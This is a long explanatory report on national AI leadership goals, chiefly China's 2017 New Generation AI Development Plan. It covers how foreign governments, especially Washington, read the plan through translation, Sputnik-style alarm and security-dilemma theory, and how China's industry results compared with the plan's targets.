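# National goals of AI leadership and how foreign governments read them

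## What a national AI leadership goal is and how governments judge one another's intentions

A national AI leadership goal is a government's public statement that its country will be first, or among the first, in artificial intelligence, often by a given year. The best known comes from China's State Council, the country's cabinet, which wrote in July 2017 that by 2030 Chinese AI should reach "world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation center", as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The American counterpart is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which the government introduces with "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence."

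Governments in Russia, the Gulf, South Korea and Europe have set goals of their own. Officials and analysts abroad read these goals for clues to what a rival will do, and sometimes make policy based on what they infer. This is difficult because "lead" can mean several things and a published goal is weak evidence of what a government intends.

### Four meanings of leadership

AI leadership can mean having the most capable models (the trained systems behind products such as chatbots), the largest industry, the widest use, or the power to set rules and technical standards that other countries follow. The White House wanted the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to lead in applying them, and it wanted other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. China's State Council set separate aims for research, industry revenue, applications, and laws and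 ethical norms. In the same document, it admitted that China still trailed developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips.

AI developers need compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. A government can try to limit another country's compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad. In AI, these controls mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them.

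A country's lead can be large in one of the four kinds of leadership and small in another. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported figures from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Private investment in AI in 2025, which excludes state funding, was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. American companies produced 50 notable models that year and Chinese companies produced 30, but the American lead in model performance was under three percentage points.

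The United States ranked 21st in AI diffusion, the spread of the technology into ordinary use, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3% of its working-age population used AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first. Singapore reached 63.4%, and Norway, Ireland and France were each just under half, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts as much as one who works with it all day. It estimates the number from activity on its own platforms, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The ranking is therefore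 a poor guide to how the United States compares with China, but it is good enough to show that the country with the strongest models can trail twenty others in using them.

Power over rules is harder to measure. The White House expects it to follow from size: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards", according to the government's web page on its *AI Action Plan*. This prediction could be wrong, because a government can buy foreign models and still write its own laws for them.

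In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the Chinese plan, doubted that a single ranking of countries made sense, because many applications depend on data from one language, culture or place. For example, a Chinese company might make the world's best language software for Chinese speakers but have nothing to sell to anyone else.

### The audiences of a strategy

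The first readers of the 2017 plan were Chinese officials. The State Council's *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens with a notice instructing provincial governments, ministries and other bodies under its control to "please carefully implement" it. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) explains that the industry ministry then wrote a three-year plan with nearer targets, one of several documents that filled in parts of the larger plan. According to *China's AI Ambitions*, a note from the European Chamber, which represents European business in China, State Council papers have traditionally prompted local governments and private companies to act quickly.

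Bureaucratic politics also shaped the text. Creemers thought the drafters had added several phrases purely "to soothe ruffled feathers within a complex bureaucracy". Triolo and Webster thought the science ministry had influenced the plan. The ministry was losing power, and the plan gave it a new office for promoting AI. None of them concluded that the plan was empty. Creemers and colleagues expected substantial funding to follow, most of it for domestic problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

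Investors also responded to China's AI plan. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that shares in one Chinese company, CSG Smart Science & Technology, rose as much as 9.3%. The government addressed foreigners directly through the state news agency Xinhua, in whose English-language report *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) a vice minister of science presented the plan as a step towards making China a global leader in science and technology.

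The American plan had a similar range of readers. It gave federal agencies more than 90 policy actions to carry out, according to the White House press release (2025). For business and the public at home, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise in which the head of the software company Box welcomed the "mission to win the AI race". The plan's wording also varies slightly between sources. The excerpt in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by the Washington think tank CNAS, promises the winner "economic and military benefits", while the same sentence on the government's web page has "economic and security benefits". An official in Beijing could reasonably be unsure which version better reflects American intentions.

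A rival government reads all this without the background that the first readers had. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist whose work is the usual starting point on misperception, thought this a common source of error. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) proposed that people misunderstand a message when sender and receiver have different concerns in mind, and that people who have spent a long time on a plan overestimate how clear it will be to others. One of his examples is the warning Washington sent to Pearl Harbor in November 1941 to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but the general at Pearl Harbor took it to mean sabotage. They were on the same side and spoke the same language, whereas AI plans usually reach foreign governments through a translation and then a paraphrase. For example, the European Chamber's note describes China as aiming to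 be "the dominant global player in artificial intelligence by 2030", which is much stronger than "primary AI innovation center".

### Inferring intention from words, money and capability

Jervis used a state's "intention" to mean the ways it expects to act across a wide range of future situations, which are seldom specific, well-developed plans. A target for 2030 therefore leaves out most of what a rival wants to know, such as what the government would do with a lead. To judge this, rivals look at the government's announcements, spending, and capabilities.

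Announcements are weak evidence of a government's intentions. A government that wants to dominate its neighbours and one that wants growth and better hospitals could publish the same sentence about leading the world in AI. Spending is harder to fake, but a data centre serves either purpose. A state's capabilities are also a weaker guide to its intentions than they were with earlier weapons. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products, make it cheap to convert civilian AI to military use, and so hard to tell why a state is building them.

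Foreign observers may also credit a government with capabilities that belong to private companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Those writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

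Words alone are weak evidence of a state's intentions, so scholars of international relations typically look for costly signals. A signal is a statement or act from which others infer intentions, and it is costly if a state without the intention would be unlikely to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending up front on something like mobilizing troops. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied the idea to AI and included two further kinds. Installment costs fall due over time, as when a state agrees to keep accounting for the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can earn them back later, as with investment in models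 whose workings people can interpret.

A leadership goal with a deadline commits a government to some degree, because officials who miss the target will look foolish, and the money spent pursuing it can't be recovered. The goal and the spending together are decent evidence that the government means to build AI. They are much weaker evidence of its motives, because a state seeking prosperity and a state seeking domination would both be willing to set such a goal and fund it.

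Reassuring other governments would be even harder if AI became powerful enough to give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field and to keep that position indefinitely. Some writers think this advantage could go to the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly everything. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, and they find two obstacles. First, a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial beside what a state could gain once it had the advantage, so an aggressive government could act restrained and wait. Second, intentions change because leaders leave office and power alters the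 people who hold it, so even an honest promise now is poor evidence of what a future government would do.

Patell and Guest stress that a decisive advantage may be impossible. So does the writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union followed with the atomic bomb. People who believe in a decisive advantage see a rival's wish to "lead" as a threat to national survival, while skeptics see something closer to ordinary industrial policy described in ambitious terms.

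### The security dilemma

A government might still have reason to worry about a rival even if it could establish that the rival only wanted to be safe. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that "many of the means by which a state tries to increase its security" make other states less secure, a problem called the security dilemma.

Jervis's main example is naval. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were half right.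 The German navy was directed against them, but they overlooked the threat the Royal Navy already posed to German colonies and trade.

A smaller case from the same article shows how the dilemma narrows what officials consider. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army weighed whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It examined what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not discuss the possibility that neither side would build.

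The security dilemma is more severe when a state could not survive a rival's head start, because it must then act early instead of waiting to see what the rival does, and acting early alarms other states. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Officials who expect AI to give a decisive advantage are in much the same position as those supporters.

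Scholars disagree about how much choice governments have over whether to compete. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If so, the wording of a national plan probably matters little. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think wording matters a lot. They argue that each country takes the other's faster investment as a sign of aggressive intent, so politicians who describe AI as a race may start one. This is plausible, but their essay gives no example of Beijing or Washington reacting to the other's words.

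### Seeing a threat that is absent and missing one that is present

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two opposite ways that governments misjudge a rival and links each to a world war. In the spiral model, inspired by 1914, two states exaggerate each other's hostility, rely on threats, and frighten each other into a war over differences they could have settled. In the model based on the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight, and their offers of compromise encourage the aggressor. Jervis warned that neither war fits its model very well. He thought Hitler would have fought anyway, and that governments may have judged one another's intentions broadly accurately before 1914.

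Correcting for one mistake makes the other worse, because concessions calm a frightened state but embolden an aggressive one, as MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explain. An American official who thinks that China wants dominance will see export controls on chips as keeping a weapon from an adversary, while a colleague who thinks that China mostly wants growth will worry that the controls persuade Beijing of American hostility. The notes add that concessions are riskier when they hand over resources that help the other side take more later. Compute is arguably such a resource, since a country can use the chips it buys now to train the models it will compete with next year.

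Jervis believed that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders like to think well of themselves, so they find it hard to imagine that anyone fears them. In 1950, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat. China did intervene, and American leaders concluded that it must be unremittingly hostile. States also overestimate hostility because threatening acts tend to be dramatic, while cooperative ones can go almost unnoticed.

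This is an informed judgment, not the result of counting cases. Jervis observed that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations and so know little about how accurately friendly states see each other. He also thought that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards with access to every record.

Several hypotheses in his 1968 article still fit national AI plans closely. People tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. They also see other governments as more centralized and disciplined than they are, so officials in Washington can mistake a text that Chinese ministries negotiated among themselves for a single, unified position. And people who are not hiding their intentions assume that those intentions are clear to others. An American official who uses "dominance" to mean good jobs and strong exports may never consider how the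 word comes across in Chinese.

A suspicious observer can be right without using a better method than a trusting one. Jervis noted that Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs just as Chamberlain did, though Churchill was correct. Evidence helps when only one of the competing explanations can account for it. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, he might have wanted to unite the Germans or to conquer without limit. The takeover of Czechoslovakia fitted only the second explanation. A research budget or a target for 2030 therefore reveals very little about a country's intentions, because a country seeking prosperity and a country seeking domination would each have both.

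Where doubt remains, Jervis advised governments to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions prove wrong. This means showing that they are firm and willing to fight, while also reassuring the other side and credibly showing that they are ready to consider its interests. He admitted that this was difficult and that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do it.

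## China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030

The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 8, 2017 and published it on July 20. The plan is long, covering orchards, courtrooms and care for the elderly among other subjects, and its goal for 2030 takes up a few lines.

### Origins

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was among the world's strongest Go players. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Go comes from China, and searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, rose more after the match than at any other time that year. In April, thinkers from two of China's top military bodies joined a workshop on what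 the result meant for command in war.

In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, a Chinese player ranked first in the world, and the government banned Chinese outlets from covering the match. The State Council finished the plan only weeks later, so this second match could have done little more than confirm a decision officials had already made.

American policy was probably another influence. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Baidu searches jumped again. Ding cites analysts who found the plan so similar to these reports that its drafters seemed to know them well. He thinks this is reasonable but warns of "mirror-imaging", assuming that a foreign government reacts to events as one's own would. Similar wording is also weak evidence of copying when two governments describe the same technology.

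The plan also built on earlier Chinese programmes. In 2006 the State Council set up sixteen "megaprojects", large state research programmes in fields such as chips and nuclear reactors, and in July 2016 it announced fifteen more. The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed another, called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", which the government added to the list in February 2017. Meanwhile, four agencies had issued a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market of hundreds of billions of yuan.

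The 2017 plan put a new implementation office in the science ministry and, according to Ding, did not mention the industry ministry, the economic planning agency or the internet regulator. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read this as the science ministry claiming authority over high technology. That reading fits Triolo and Webster's observation that the plan connects AI to nearly every other notable science programme. But when the office opened four months later, fifteen government bodies had a part in it, and in December the industry ministry issued its own AI plan.

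The plan gave a different reason for acting. It said that "the world's major developed countries" had already made AI a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China had to seize the initiative. This was partly true, since the American reports were nine months old. It was also a convenient argument for a ministry that wanted money and authority. Either way, the Chinese government presented its plan as a response to other countries, as Jervis's spiral model would predict for a state that feels it is catching up.

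### The three steps

The State Council divided its goals into three steps. The wording below is from DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the most widely used English translation.

| Year | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan |
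| 2025 | "Major breakthroughs" in basic theory, with "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at "world-leading levels", and China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan |

One trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time. The plan also called for China to have its first ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, an initial set of AI laws by 2025, and a more complete set by 2030.

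The industry targets looked very ambitious in 2017. iiMedia Research, a market research firm, put the Chinese AI industry at about 15 billion yuan that year, so the 2020 target required it to grow tenfold in three years. Ding found that the 2025 target was nearly half of the highest world market forecast collected by the consultancy McKinsey.

### Weaknesses, welfare, surveillance and defence

The drafters considered China a world leader in speech and image recognition, and it ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents. But they also listed gaps in major original results, core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment, basic materials and software. They wrote that top AI talent was "far from meeting demand" and that Chinese companies and research institutes had not yet built products and supply chains with international influence. Officials acknowledged these gaps openly in China,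 and Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science, repeated the list almost word for word in a Chinese-language interview with Xinhua.

Most of the plan is about the economy and public services. China's economic growth had slowed, and the plan aimed to make AI a new source of growth. It called for smart farms, fisheries and orchards, robots that could work with surgeons, and software to help judges analyse evidence. To cope with an ageing population, it proposed health monitors that people could wear at home and digital companions for the elderly. It also called for schools to teach programming.

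The plan also covers surveillance. AI is meant to detect "group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and the plan says it will play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. The plan calls for police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, and for monitoring platforms in residential communities. Kania, another of DigiChina's translators, pointed out that in 2017 the authorities were already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents.

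Military use is one of the plan's six main tasks and is covered in a single paragraph, though defence comes up in several other places. The drafters wanted civilian and military researchers to share results with each other, under a policy called civil-military integration (or fusion). They expected AI to support command decisions, war games and equipment. Creemers objected to foreign commentary that concentrated on military use, because modernizing the army was one goal among many. Kania took the military goal more seriously, but thought that moving breakthroughs between civilian and military use would "not necessarily be straightforward".

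A civilian reader can fairly describe the 2017 plan as economic, and a foreign defence ministry is also right to note that the State Council told civilian laboratories to help the army. The number of lines on each subject does not show whether the plan is mainly economic or military, since a government would not publish its most important military plans in a document like this.

The sections on safety and ethics are more detailed than many foreign summaries suggest. The plan calls for rules on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, starting with self-driving cars and service robots. It also calls for regulators to supervise algorithms from design to use, with attention to jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It proposes international work on common problems, including one that DigiChina translated as "robot alienation". Triolo and Webster called this attention to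 regulation "uncommonly foresighted", but expected the rules to reflect the Chinese government's own approach to governing.

The plan contains very little about general AI. The usual Chinese term for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, appears once, in a list of research topics, and DigiChina translated it as "common AI". The plan also sets a research goal for people and machines to work together in a "hybrid" intelligence that would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". These passages show that the drafters knew of the idea, but neither is tied to a date, a budget or the industry targets.

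### "Primary", "major" and "world leader"

The plan's most quoted phrase is less definite in Chinese than in English. In the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), China is to become a *shijie zhuyao* ("world main" or "world major") centre of AI innovation. Chinese has no word for "the" or "a", so the phrase could mean the world's main centre or one of its main centres. The plan uses the same two words in "the world's major developed countries", where they describe more than one country.

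Translators and reporters worded the goal differently in English. Ding, DigiChina and the OECD's summary, *National New Generation AI Plan*, used "primary", while Kania used "premier". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs, in its translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), wrote "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". Xinhua told its English readers that China would be "a major center for AI innovation", and *China Issues Guidelines on Developing AI*, from the Shanghai business news service Yicai Global, used "a global innovation center".

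Xinhua had reason to choose the milder version because it was writing for foreigners. In the same report Li Meng, a vice minister of science, denied that the plan was "aimed at challenging the international status of certain countries". But the report did little to hide the ambition, since it also referred to China "leading the world in AI technology and applications by 2030".

"World-leading" is similarly ambiguous. The Chinese word, *lingxian*, can describe a standard that several competitors reach at once. The drafters applied it to "a number of" Chinese companies that they hoped to see by 2020, and those companies could not all be first. In the 2030 goal they also qualified it with *zongti*, meaning "on the whole", which both full translations leave out. The Foundation's version also contains an error that weakens the 2030 goal for China's AI industry. It uses "the international advanced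 level" where the original has the stronger *lingxian*.

The text therefore supports the claim that China meant to be among the top countries in AI by 2030, and quite possibly first, but not the claim that it meant to dominate AI or keep others out.

News headlines dropped most of these qualifications. One of the clearest examples is from Caixin, a respected business magazine in Beijing, which ran the headline *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025*. The body of the article gives 2030 as the year for becoming "a major center". The 2025 date comes from the plan's second step, in which only some technologies and applications were to be world-leading. By omitting the word "some", the headline put the whole goal five years too early.

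### How the plan works inside China

Creemers thought the plan was "not a moonshot", because the American Moon programme had one simple goal and anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. He compared the AI plan to a child's list for Santa Claus, with many wishes and little explanation of how to fulfil them apart from spending money. He expected it to run into some of the same trouble as China's earlier drive to put government and business online, which also had several competing objectives. That drive produced very successful internet companies and rapid growth in internet use, but also security and compatibility problems that lasted for years.

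He still took the plan seriously because officials had put political capital into writing it. Kania went further and thought China might surpass the United States. She wrote that the plan's talk of innovation might remain aspirational if it were "only rhetoric", but it came with a detailed agenda, sustained attention and significant funding.

Kania was right about the detail, but the State Council did not say how much it would spend. The yuan figures in the plan are targets for the size of the industry, most of which belongs to private companies. The drafters told officials to make full use of existing funds and wanted the market to play the dominant role in financing AI.

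In its 2020 call for research proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered 560 million yuan of central government money, then about $80 million, for 22 research tasks under the AI megaproject. Applicants working on chips had to match the state's money, and those working on applications and shared technologies had to find at least twice as much. This was one year of one programme, so it greatly understates central spending, but others had promised far more. Ding reports that the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out, and that Alibaba, the e-commerce company, announced $15 billion for research in AI and related fields three months after it.

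The industry ministry's three-year plan of December 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), included these goals for 2020:

- Speech recognition in Chinese was to reach an average accuracy of 96%.
- Face recognition in complex, moving scenes was to identify people correctly more than 90% of the time.
- Translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85% accurate.
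- Medical imaging systems were to have a false negative rate below 1% and a false positive rate below 5%.
- Chips for training AI in data centres were to perform 128 trillion operations a second.
- Smart televisions were to have more than 90% of the television market.

According to Ding, the ministry brought together thirty leading companies to develop its indicators, which probably explains why the goals are closer to a list of products than to a bid for world leadership. They are also easier to check than the State Council's goals, although the ministry does not specify a test for its accuracy figures. A system that scores 96% on clear recordings may do much worse on a noisy street.

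Other parts of the government followed within months. The Ministry of Education's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) set out how universities should improve their AI courses and train more specialists by 2030. Another 2018 document, translated in CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*, set 2020 goals for sixteen kinds of product and included the forms that companies needed to apply for support. In May 2018, Jiangsu province sent its cities the provincial Economic and Information Technology Commission's *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018), a set of measures for carrying out both the State Council's plan and the industry ministry's.

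The government also chose several companies, none of them named in the State Council's text, to run national platforms that other developers could use. *The Plan*, a short guide by MacroPolo, a research group that studies China's economy, lists Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

Ding concluded that ministries, provinces, laboratories and companies were each pursuing their own interests, many since before the plan, and that it was a mistake to see Chinese AI policy as a single programme run from the top. Triolo and Webster expected China to be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, mainly because of momentum in the private sector, and doubted that a government plan would be decisive.

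### Results against the industry targets

Whether China met its 2020 target depends on which official figure one uses. A vice minister of industry put the core AI industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). On that count, the industry had to triple in one year to reach the target of 150 billion. Four months later, Xinhua reported that the AI industry had reached 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, twice the target. This figure came from a research institute under the same ministry. The institute put growth at 15.1%, which implies a 2019 figure of about 263 billion, or five times the vice minister's.

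The most likely explanation is that the two were counting different things. The State Council did not define "core" or "related" industries in its plan. Ding looked for a definition in the earlier three-year plan, in which the core included basic research, chips, sensors and general techniques such as computer vision, but not smart cars, robots or wearable devices. A count that included some of those products would be much larger.

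Ding takes the plan's targets to refer to gross output, which counts all sales, including those between companies. If a chip maker sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, gross output counts the chip's value more than once. It can therefore grow faster than the industry's contribution to the economy.

By the official count, China's core AI industry in 2025 was three times the target for that year and already above the target for 2030. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, with over 6,200 companies. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that a ministry official gave the same figure in December 2026, when there were more than 6,600 companies.

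The exact total is doubtful. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) describes it as an estimate by a research institute under the ministry, up 40% from 2024, which implies about 860 billion yuan that year. But Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and describes this as half of the national total, which implies only about 700 billion nationally.

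Local figures are also hard to reconcile with the national total. Shanghai's AI industry exceeded 550 billion yuan in 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). Even if Beijing's industry did not grow between 2024 and 2025, the two cities would account for three quarters of the national total. That would leave only a quarter for the rest of the country, including Shenzhen, where Tencent and Huawei are based, and Hangzhou, where Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek are based. Shanghai is probably using a broader definition than the ministry. Cities also have a reason to report high numbers when they set their own targets, as Beijing did in its municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026).

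These discrepancies are too small to change the verdict for 2025. Even if the true figure were half the official one, China would have beaten its target of 400 billion. How much credit the plan deserves is harder to judge. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, have driven much of the growth since 2022, but they were not among the megaproject's five research directions. Those were big data, "cross-media" systems that combine sight, sound and language, swarms, human-machine hybrids and autonomous machines. The plan may still have helped by training engineers and encouraging local officials to support AI companies, but the industry figures don't show how much of the growth came from the plan and how much from a worldwide boom.

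### Results against the goal of leadership

Comparisons of models suggest that China met the modest part of its 2025 goal, to have some technologies and applications at a world-leading level. As of March 10, 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). Only the United States had more. This is a strong position and fits the narrow performance gap that the AI Index found, but it does not make China the world's primary centre.

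Chinese media have also used a more flattering measure, the number of models released. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) ranked the country first because it had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40%. This measure gives a minor variant from a small company the same weight as the best model in the world, so it mostly reflects how many Chinese organisations were building models.

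Several of the State Council's goals cannot be measured. There is no agreed test for a "major breakthrough" in theory, for being in the "first echelon" of industry, or for occupying "the commanding heights of AI technology". The plan also does not define the world's primary (or major) innovation centre, and which country qualifies would depend on the kind of leadership measured. The plan provides for yearly and mid-term evaluations and lets officials adjust its programmes as technology changes, so the government can also revise its goals. China's AI plans of 2025 and 2026 have already made some such revisions.

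The weaknesses the drafters listed in 2017 are a better test, because Chinese officials still report on them. At the December 2026 conference where he announced the 1.2 trillion yuan, Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the ministry would keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, both of which the State Council had listed in 2017.

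## How Washington read the 2017 plan

Within four months of the 2017 plan's publication, Americans were comparing it to Sputnik, as advisers to the Chinese government had done with AlphaGo's victory. At a CNAS conference on AI and security in Washington on November 1, 2017, Eric Schmidt recalled that the United States had created NASA after the Soviet launch and said "This is that moment", according to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). Schmidt chaired both Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders that advised the Pentagon on technology.

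Schmidt wanted a national AI strategy, more money for basic research and easier entry for foreign computer scientists. He said the country might act from fear or from a wish to lead, and added, "I don't care how we get there." He also praised the interstate highways as a useful product of the Sputnik era, though Congress had funded them in 1956, a year before Sputnik.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, made the same comparison that day in an interview with the trade publication Breaking Defense. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) relayed the interview to a wider audience. Work wanted the highest levels of the federal government to respond, as they had after Sputnik.

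The Sputnik comparison was a poor fit in one respect, since the Soviet Union had put a satellite into orbit, while the State Council had published a list of aims and admitted that China was behind. Some readers missed the admission. An opinion piece in VentureBeat that November called China's rise "today's Sputnik moment" and listed Chinese papers and patents among the reasons China was ahead of the United States in innovation, although the plan ranked China second in both.

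### Schmidt's summary and the text

Schmidt told the conference that he had read the plan and found it "pretty simple". He then summarized it in three lines, one for each of the State Council's steps.

| Year | The State Council's goal | Schmidt's summary | What he changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | "they will have caught up" | Very little |
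| 2025 | "Some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | "they will be better than us" | Dropped "some"; added a comparison with the United States |
| 2030 | "World-leading levels" and "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "they will dominate the industries of AI" | Dropped the innovation centre; added domination |

Schmidt's line for 2025 departs furthest from the plan's text. The plan's three steps do not name the United States or any other country. A country can also lead the world in speech recognition while trailing in chips, which is roughly what the plan anticipated. "Dominate" has a little more support, because the State Council did want Chinese AI companies to be as competitive as any in the world by 2030. But "dominate" implies a single leader, while several countries can be "world-leading" at once. Schmidt presented all this as Beijing's own position, telling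 the audience that the Chinese government "said that".

His own forecast was much milder. When an audience member asked about the next five years, Schmidt said he assumed that the American lead would continue, that the two countries might be level at the end, and that it was "hard to see how China would have passed us". Reporters mostly overlooked this. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presents his summary of the plan as his own prediction, though the article is more careful and notes that he disliked the term "arms race". The headline of the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) conflicts with its text, in which Schmidt expects the United States to stay ahead for five years. The Washington Examiner's *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* went further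 and attributed a civilian cabinet's plan to the military.

Better information had been available since August 1, three months before the conference, when DigiChina posted its full translation. That same day Creemers, one of the translators, warned against reading the plan as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". Schmidt's version was shorter and easier to remember, and he had more prestige than the translators. The month after the conference, Gregory Allen, a fellow at CNAS, cited Schmidt's speech in a post for the Council on Foreign Relations as a "wake-up call" about the end of unchallenged American supremacy in technology.

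Officials and lobbyists soon spoke of China's intentions in similar terms. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* quotes Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, describing China as saying it would do "whatever it takes to surpass the United States". The 2017 plan contains no such sentence, though Rice may have meant China's ambitions in general. She thought an American response was inevitable once another country talked that way. Brookings also quotes the head of a technology trade association, who saw "hysteria" in Washington about losing the lead to China.

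### Allen's meetings in China

Allen went to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met senior foreign ministry officials, leaders of military AI research organizations, scholars at government think tanks and executives of AI companies. CNAS published his study, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, in February 2019. He warned that any generalization about China's leaders was "inherently presumptuous", since they disagree among themselves, but he thought most American commentary was far from accurate.

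Allen concluded that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, believed that being at the forefront of AI was critical to future military and economic competition. He found that they wanted to lead the world in the technology and depend less on imports. His best public evidence was a Politburo study session in October 2018, at which Xi said that China must march "in the front ranks" of AI theory and occupy "the high ground" in core technologies. The session showed that the plan had the top leadership's backing, which readers could not have learned from its text alone. Xi's wording was also closer to the cautious reading of the goal than to Schmidt's, since more than one country can be in the front ranks.

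The people Allen met were worried about an arms race. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, called for cooperation against the "threat of AI", and one official told Allen that AI might make states more willing to attack because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. Allen also heard an executive of Norinco, a large state arms company, predict that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. Allen thought the Chinese worry could be sincere, because governments have often complained about arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of China's proposal at the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, because it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have had no effect.

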